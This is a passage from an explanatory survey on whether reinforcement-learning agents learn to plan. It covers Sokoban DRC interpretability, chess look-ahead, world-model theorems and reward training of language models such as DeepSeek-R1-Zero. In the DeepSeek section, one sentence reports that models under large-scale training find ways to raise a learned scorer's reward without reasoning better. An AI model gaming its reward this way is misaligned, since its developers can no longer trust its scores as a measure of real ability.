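These are the percentages of test levels that each network solved:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
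| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network, without memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which imagines future steps with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory not arranged like the board | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, built in the shape of a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network, built around a planning calculation | 12% | 56% |

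The three networks designed to imitate planning all did worse than a plain convolutional network. The comparison is slightly unfair to I2A, which solved 90% of levels in its original tests, where its designers had trained its model in advance and generated unlimited new levels. Even so, good results evidently did not require a design that resembles planning.

The DRC also generalised to levels unlike those in its training. With seven boxes instead of four, the DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, while that of a smaller version with one layer and one pass fell by 18.5 points. I2A's had fallen by 34 points in the same kind of test. When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 levels, the large DRC's success rate was only 6.5 points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the small one's was 33.5 points lower. These results fit the first two behavioural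 signs of planning, handling new situations and learning from limited data.

Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A nine-layer DRC solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of testing. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues also tried the DRC on five Atari games chosen for their "planning flavor": Alien, Asteroids, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down. It set records on three and was competitive on the other two. With longer training, it scored over 75,000 on Ms. Pac-Man, where the DQN had scored 2,311. But it clearly beat ordinary recurrent networks on only two of the games, and high scores on these games don't establish planning, since learned values had already produced the Breakout tunnel without it.

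### How much of this needs memory?

The two memoryless networks in the table, which chose each move from the current picture alone in one pass, solved over 90% of the levels. Guez and colleagues also trained a small DRC with one layer and one pass, and wiped its memory at every step. It solved about 95% of the easy levels. A high score on these levels is therefore poor evidence that an agent continues a plan from one move to the next.

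They used that small network to find harder levels. A new level counted as medium if the network failed it ten times. The hard set consisted of medium levels that a larger, trained DRC had also failed ten times.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment, training a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet on easy levels only. The ResNet had 3.07 million adjustable numbers and the DRC 1.29 million. These are the percentages of levels they solved:

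| Training steps | Easy, ResNet | Easy, DRC | Medium, ResNet | Medium, DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

By the end of training, the networks were nearly equal on easy levels, but the DRC was 17 points ahead on medium ones, where any benefit from planning across several moves should show. This comparison needs some care because the medium set consists of levels that a memoryless network had failed.

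The DRC's lead may also reflect faster learning more than a different kind of skill. After 100 million steps, the DRC solved 95.4% of easy levels and 47.9% of medium ones. The ResNet took a billion steps to reach 95.4% on easy levels, and by then it solved 50.0% of medium ones. A network without memory might still plan, since a deep network could work out a new plan within each forward pass.

### Time to think

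The third behavioural sign is that performance improves with extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture didn't change, but the DRC could keep updating its memory. It then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, whereas the ordinary LSTM didn't improve. Bush and colleagues found the same effect on both medium and hard levels in a DRC they had trained separately.

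Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six idle steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. Their tests at different points in training showed that most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, less than 5% of the DRC's total. The benefit grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suggested that the network had become better at detecting when a medium level needed more computation, so forced waiting helped less.

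The extra time mainly prevented premature pushes. On levels that the DRC solved only after six idle steps, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one level, without them, it first moved a box that didn't need to move yet, then blocked another box's path while pushing a third to its target. With the idle steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that worked.

More time didn't always help the agent. On one level, it found a slower solution after waiting, and on another it succeeded with up to 16 idle steps but failed with 32 or more. An exact search with a good model wouldn't lose a solution by running longer, so the DRC's method must be less reliable than exact search.

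### Pacing before a push

The DRC also learned to take extra time without being forced. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, before the agent had made many pushes it couldn't undo. The agent had no action for standing still, so pacing was its only safe way to delay, even though every step carried a penalty.

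The researchers tested whether the agent moved in cycles to gain time. When they forced it to stay idle for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also stopped the agent just before a cycle and made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, so the extra time evidently mattered more than the walking.

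In another test, they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total time they spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant. This is strong evidence that most of the cycles were a learned way to get more computation, though some were probably accidents. For example, once an agent had made a level impossible, it often walked in circles until time ran out.

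Reward can teach a network to pause even if thinking isn't rewarded directly. In this version of the game, each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and finishing a level earned a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, a four-step pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. But pausing can help only if the network already does something useful during those steps.

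In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied agents with "thought" actions, which earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged. They proved that whether such an agent learns to think depends on the policy it starts with. In their model, taking a thought action amounts to improving the policy by one step before acting again. This is consistent with the pacing DRC, which gives up a little reward and then makes better moves.

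Other researchers have built in a means of deliberating and used reward to teach the network when to use it. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) gave a recurrent network "mental" actions that requested information from a separate module, for a small penalty. In a planning task, the network learned a strategy similar to best-first search, which keeps extending whichever option looks most promising. The network in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* likewise learned when to simulate its own future actions. Both networks learned to manage deliberation with machinery that their designers had partly supplied, whereas the DRC had to develop any such procedure itself.

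### Could rules of thumb explain it?

The idle-step results show that the DRC does not have a fixed response to each picture, because waiting changes its later moves even though the picture stays the same. The DRC is therefore not a reactive policy in the strict sense, at least on the levels where waiting makes a difference.

However, a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might still produce all three behavioural signs without ever comparing two possible futures. Suppose the memory for each part of the board holds a tentative push for any box there, and each pass adjusts that push to fit the neighbouring parts. The network might need several passes before the pushes no longer conflict, so it would improve with time. Because it applies the same rules everywhere on the board, it could also learn from relatively few levels and handle new layouts and extra boxes.

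The DRC's failures show that it hasn't learned a general search procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that only accepts 10 by 10 boards, then tested the network on larger ones. It solved some levels three to four times as large as those in training, including one that needed 128 idle steps. But on a simple series of zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none that were 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how many idle steps it took. In another level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

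They also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of positions A* had to examine poorly predicted how many idle steps the DRC needed, so the DRC probably doesn't search the way A* does. But it could still be searching in a different way, and a planner that judges its plans badly could make the same mistakes as the DRC.

Better behavioural tests can rule out particular shortcuts, as swapping the doors does in the two-step task, but they can't rule out all of them, because two networks can choose the same moves through different computations. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers can check whether it contains a route for each box before the agent has pushed any of them.

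## What has been found inside networks that seem to plan?

The DRC, the recurrent network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, holds routes for its boxes in memory before pushing them. Researchers have read these routes, watched them change as the network computes, and altered them to change the agent's behavior. This is the best evidence so far that model-free training can produce deliberation, but nearly all of it comes from one kind of network and one puzzle.

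### Reading a plan from memory

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3), the version that makes three passes through its layers before each move. It solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. For each square of the 8 by 8 board, each layer's memory holds 32 numbers. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan square by square, and looked for two facts about every square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again and, if so, from which direction
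- whether the agent will push a box off it again and, if so, in which direction

The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers let the agent finish its games, then labelled the earlier positions with what it went on to do.

Bush and colleagues read the memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a given fact from a network's internal numbers. For each possible answer, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers for a square by 32 weights and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights in all, a probe is too simple to work out a route by itself. As a check, they also trained probes on the board instead of the memory.

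The table shows F1 scores for the second layer, averaged over the five answers. F1 is 1 if a probe finds every case of an answer and raises no false alarms.

| Fact | Memory, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Board, one square | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Where it will push boxes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Much of what will happen on a square can be predicted from the network's memory for that square, but little can be predicted from what is there now. Including the neighbouring squares doubled the scores for predictions from the board but barely changed those for predictions from the memory, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

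Bush and colleagues also looked for a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes given a whole layer's activations predicted the agent's next ten actions only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan therefore resembles a map marked with directions more than an ordered list of moves.

### Watching the plan develop

Decoding the memory after each pass shows the arrows extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. In some levels, the network first marked a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it reassigned a box to a different target.

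To see whether more computation improved the plans, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels. This gave it 15 extra passes while the picture stayed the same. Over those passes, the decoded arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read well were also the ones that solved more levels when given extra time.

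### Changing the plan

A probe can detect information that a network stores but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the memory of the first square on the long route. If the agent uses the directions that the probe detects, it should then take the long route.

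They did this for the agent's own path in 200 levels and for a box's path in another 200. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size. These are the percentages of levels that the agent solved by the long route:

| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
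| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results for the agent's path varied, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so some worked quite often. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The box results at the last layer are harder to explain that way, because random vectors almost never worked there. Decoding the memory after the change also showed a new plan along the long route. The arrows are therefore part of how the agent chooses its moves.

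### How the network builds a route

Probes can show what information a network stores, but not how the network computes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the calculation in the DRC that had learned to pace before a push. The DRC's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store future moves, which they named path channels. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

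Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. The network can therefore hold two plans for the same square, such as pushing one box rightward across it now and another downward across it later.

The routes grow through kernels, small grids of weights like the filters in the DQN. The process has four parts, which run together:

1. Some kernels respond to the picture by marking possible moves next to boxes and targets.
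2. Others extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They extend it more strongly in a straight line than round a corner, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along the route and erase it, which lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

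In one 20 by 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target continued straight at a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall, the route faded, and another route grew from the junction and met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the first route didn't fade, and the plan went straight through the wall.

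They also tested how much the agent depends on the stored routes. They erased what a channel carried over from earlier computation, but still let it respond to the current picture. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

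This account also explains why the DRC had failed on large zigzag levels however long it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels shrink as a route gets longer, so on a large board the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares and extra time can't help. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 fixed this for zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and for one 40 by 40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results show that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The success of this fix is good evidence that the researchers had understood the cause of the failure.

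They found similar channels and kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points, using a cruder automatic method to label the channels.

### Is this planning or a set of local rules?

Behavioural tests had left open the possibility that the DRC only adjusts a tentative push on each square to fit its neighbours. Its kernels do work roughly like that, but together they extend possible routes, discard those that run into walls and choose among the rest. They also encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game, although nobody designed the network to have one. The DRC therefore meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions, because it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

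The network evaluates routes crudely, however. The agent received a small penalty for every step in training, but the network's path channels don't record how long a route is. It usually picks the shorter route because that one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. It chose the longer one, though a planner that added up the predicted penalties would have chosen the shorter.

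The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which route the agent takes, for no apparent reason.

### Without memory, and in another game

Sokoban suits the DRC's board-shaped memory unusually well because a push affects only neighbouring squares, and small kernels can represent such local effects most easily. Bush and colleagues also examined some cases that fit less well, in less detail.

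Bush and colleagues came closest to testing a purely reactive design with a memoryless ResNet, which has to work out any plan in a single pass through its 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own movement up to about the sixteenth. The network may therefore work out where the boxes should go before it works out how to reach them. It had found a workable plan by the tenth block in only two of the four examples they illustrated.

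Adding the probe vectors to the first block, at four times their normal strength, also made the ResNet take the long routes very reliably. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a network can build and revise a plan within one pass. If so, always using one pass doesn't show that a policy only reacts. The DQN has just five layers, so it has much less room to build and revise a plan.

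The other test used a DRC trained on a version of Minipacman. Using probes, the researchers found little sign that the network stored where the agent would go during the rest of the game, but the probes were better at predicting where it would go in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as play went on. The researchers were unsure exactly what the network represented, and they did not test whether changing that representation would change the agent's moves. They concluded that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

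In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could make the same discoveries about the Sokoban agent. They gave a group of AI agents the trained network and the research question, but no access to the web or to the earlier results. On average, the AI agents reported 8.33 of 11 findings from the original study. They were better at finding the stored concepts than at using them to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they missed the bidirectional search. This is only modest support for the original findings, because Stephen Chung worked on both studies and the AI models may have encountered the 2025 results in their training data.

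### Look-ahead in a chess network

Plans are harder to find in a chess network, because a piece can cross the board in one move and what follows depends partly on the opponent. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero that chooses its moves in a single pass, without search. The network learned by imitating searches that used an earlier model, so it is a case of amortised planning rather than of learning to look ahead from reward alone.

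Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that had one best line of play and that this network solved but a weaker one did not. Each line starts with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they called the third move.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed, then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the correct first move much less likely, the numbers on that square must have mattered.

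The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the third move would land. Replacing that square's numbers after the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The next most important square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to about 37%.

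Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues' result shows that the network uses information about a future move, at least in difficult puzzles with one clear solution. They did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that have alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Cruz also found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth move, and weak signs that it looks ahead to the seventh.

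A network can look ahead and still not use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. They examined 8,648 of these cases, nearly half of which had solutions ending in checkmate, and found the same signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found in solved puzzles.

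The later layers tended to favour safe moves over aggressive ones such as sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong this way. The preference, which works in most positions, had overridden a correct calculation. Researchers who find a plan inside a network therefore also have to check that the plan decides the action before they can predict what the network will do.

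### Must a capable agent contain a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a mathematical approach that applies to any kind of network. They proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must encode a model of its environment in its policy. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
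- The agent sees the full state and receives its goal as an input.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Then

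|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose P is 0.8 and the agent always does as well as possible, so δ is 0. If the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true value. If it can handle only two steps, the estimate could be off by as much as 0.57, which makes it almost useless.

The observer recovers the probabilities by making the agent choose between goals. Suppose a door leads to a red room 80% of the time. The observer tells the agent to go through it 100 times and meet one of two goals, either reaching the red room more than 70 times or reaching it at most 70 times. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the agent chose. A capable agent will choose the first goal. As the observer raises the threshold, the agent will switch to the second goal at around 80, which shows that the probability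 is about 80%.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's last assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as they learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem proves that a broadly competent agent must contain knowledge of how its environment works, but it doesn't prove that the agent uses that knowledge to plan. A reactive policy could satisfy the theorem. For example, a universal plan has an entry for every state and goal, and an observer could recover the environment's probabilities from those entries.

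The theorem may not apply at all to an agent trained on one Atari game. The DQN has a single built-in goal, so an observer can't give it other goals to choose from, and Richens and colleagues found that one goal is not enough to determine the whole world model. When the DQN moves left in Breakout, an observer can tell that it assigns the highest value to that move, but not where it predicts the ball will go. The DQN also receives only the last fifth of a second of play instead of the full state. This may be a smaller obstacle, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with incomplete information and to less general agents.

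### The missing test on Atari

No published study appears to have looked for plans inside the policy of a network that plays Atari games. The nearest work from 2026, Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on two learned simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, for Breakout and Pong. The probes could read the ball's position fairly accurately in Breakout and very accurately in Pong. Shifting the corresponding internal values in IRIS also changed its predictions. But these networks predict screens rather than choose actions, and a representation of the ball's current position is not a plan.

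Bush and colleagues outlined how to test a Breakout agent for planning. Researchers would train probes to predict which bricks the agent will remove with its next ten hits, check whether a planned tunnel takes shape as the network computes, and then alter the plan to make the agent dig somewhere else. For an agent like the DQN, accurate probes alone would be weak evidence of planning, because a half-dug column on the screen already suggests which bricks will go next. Success at the other two steps would be stronger evidence, because a reactive agent should have no planned tunnel to develop or move.

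## Has reinforcement learning taught language models to deliberate?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning now deliberate in writing. Before answering a hard question, they may try one approach, check the result and start again with another. Training on reward has made this much more common and more successful. It is less clear whether the models learned to do anything they couldn't already do occasionally. That seems to depend on the task and on how often the model succeeds before training.

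### What carries over from Atari

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They can then train the base model much as Mnih and colleagues trained the DQN. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, nobody demonstrates the right steps, and the model gets no search procedure and no component for predicting what will happen.

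The main difference is that the DQN began with random weights and random actions, whereas a language model has already been trained when reinforcement learning starts. A language model that started randomly, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would have a one in a quadrillion chance of writing any particular three-token phrase, so it would almost never solve a problem. According to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the two key differences from the DQN are that language offers vastly more possible actions and that the base model's knowledge steers it towards sensible ones. They added that this knowledge may confine the model to the kinds of reasoning it already knows, because most departures from them produce nonsense and earn no reward.

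Pretraining also makes the label "model-free" less accurate. The reward training adds no predictive component, but the network has already learned to predict text, including text about what people's actions lead to. So it starts with some knowledge of consequences, which the DQN lacked.

A language model can also take more steps on a harder problem. The DQN runs its network once before each joystick move. A language model runs its network once per token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so its computation isn't limited to the fixed number of layers in a single pass. In a winding maze, the model can write down the square it has reached, read that back and work out the next one. A long chain of steps has to go through the written text, because a result from the network's last layer has no other way back to the first. Writing can therefore give a language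 model extra computation before it answers, as idle steps did for the DRC before it moved in Sokoban.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave an unusually full account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion adjustable numbers and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They trained it directly on reward, without first showing it worked examples, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 also learned from examples of readable reasoning, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what reward can do.

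The rewards came from fixed rules. For a maths problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses in the required format, which put the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The DeepSeek team did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in large-scale training tends to find ways to raise its score without reasoning any better. Researchers call this rule-based approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

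For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the update compared each one with the rest of its group. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a smaller group has eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets about +2.65, so a rarer success has a stronger effect. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

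The group's average replaces the expected return v used in the DRC's training, so no second network has to estimate v. The update also never uses the model's own estimates as targets, which avoids the runaway values seen in Q-learning.

Its weakness is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the model uses 1,500 tokens on a mistaken approach, then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer in another 500. Training makes all 2,000 tokens more likely, including the mistaken ones. But it also makes correcting a mistake more likely, which may help explain how self-correction can become more common without a separate reward.

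Training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. At rental prices, the computing cost about $202,000, not counting the base model's pretraining. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On another set of maths problems, accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% or more and stayed there.

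The AIME questions were public before the base model's training data cutoff, so the model might have seen some of them. The DeepSeek team removed text that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but acknowledged that paraphrases could have survived. A better check is the 2024 Chinese national olympiad for high schools, which took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so it was not relying on remembered answers.

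### Signs of self-correction

R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens during training. The researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", which became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and went back to check its steps from the beginning.

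Bush and colleagues compared this behaviour with the way their Sokoban agent evaluates and revises its plans. A model that writes out an approach, works through where it leads and drops it for a better one also meets their definition of planning, provided the text guides the answer. Counting words like "wait" can't establish that, because a model can write them and then carry on as before. DeepSeek-R1 spends fewer tokens on simple problems and more on hard ones, which is better evidence, although it still sometimes overthinks easy questions.

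The researchers attributed the growth in thinking time solely to the model's own adaptation, but their set-up encouraged it. They instructed the model to reason before answering. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at update 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

The base model was also pretrained on a great deal of written reasoning, including large amounts of mathematics and code, and web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this training let the base model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Reward may therefore have strengthened reasoning habits that the model had learned from text.

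### Could the base model already do it?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so testing with a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

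In one experiment, they trained a base model with 7 billion adjustable numbers on 2,000 competition problems. These are the percentages it solved as training went on:

| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
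| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but slightly reduced the number it solved when it had 256. The same thing happened in coding and in problems with pictures. On the 30 AIME problems, a base model solved 23 within its allotted attempts, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The trained model's answers were also likely outputs of the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct reasoning easier to find but added no fundamentally new kinds of reasoning.

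Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. In coding, a lucky guess is almost impossible because a program has to pass every test.

However, this conclusion is easy to overstate. A base model that finds the right answer a few times in 256 attempts usually can't tell which attempts were right. Random play on Montezuma's Revenge also reaches the first key occasionally, but this doesn't show that a random player knows how to get there. Judging possible courses of action is part of deliberation, and a model that reliably settles on a good one has learned something useful, even if it could already find it by chance before reinforcement learning.

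The training also used only about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and showed the model each of its 2,000 problems about 29 times. The results are therefore weak evidence of what much longer training on more varied problems would do.

### Longer training and harder problems

Some of the replies treat the narrowing as one stage of training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model first concentrates on solutions that already work, which can reduce the range of problems it solves, and that prolonged training then lets it explore and solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. The total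 number of problems solved can therefore stay flat or fall even while the model learns to solve new ones.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggested that imitation, rather than reward, restricts what a model explores. They pretrained a small model, with a billion adjustable numbers, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school maths. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then applied reinforcement learning, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell.

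That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in maths models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The two studies also measured different things. A model may improve at 32 attempts and still fall behind at 256, and one of the earliest copies started with about 2% accuracy, which left it more room to improve. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems until Bansal and colleagues added more maths to the pretraining text, which helped more than making the model four times larger.

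The best evidence that reward can teach a new procedure comes from a puzzle that base models couldn't solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game about building a factory that sorts robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. One family of puzzles required a program that recognised any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Their starting model, with about 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

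The model learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, because no attempt ever passed. Rewarding each attempt for the share of test cases it got right helped for about 100 updates, but almost no program passed every case. The researchers then used this partial credit as a warm-up before switching to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more updates, the model passed less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate suddenly climbed, and it ended at 100% on test puzzles it hadn't trained on.

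In practice, this result is hard to describe as making an existing solution more likely. But the partial credit gave the model information that pass-or-fail rewards don't, much as starting an Atari agent near the key made Montezuma's Revenge learnable. The test puzzles also came from the same family as the training puzzles, so the model may have learned one strategy rather than a general ability to devise strategies.

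Other experiments suggest that trained models combine familiar steps in new ways more easily than they invent new strategies. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with shapes they hadn't met. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They still had trouble when most of the calculation was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)), possibly because the model writes from left to right and so has to choose the first number before it has written the calculation that makes that number the right choice.

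Reinforcement learning has had less success in teaching models to change strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) tests models on maths problems that require a different approach from the one they trained on. Training raised accuracy on one familiar kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from a starting point of 13%. Accuracy on problems that needed a new approach stayed near zero in most settings, and in one case it fell. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to write simulations of bouncing balls. The models coped with harder versions and new combinations of features, but did poorly when a problem needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

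### A success has to turn up first

Part of the disagreement comes from how training scores answers in groups. A model learns nothing from a group with no right answers, so the hardest problems, which it most needs to learn from, are the most likely to be wasted.

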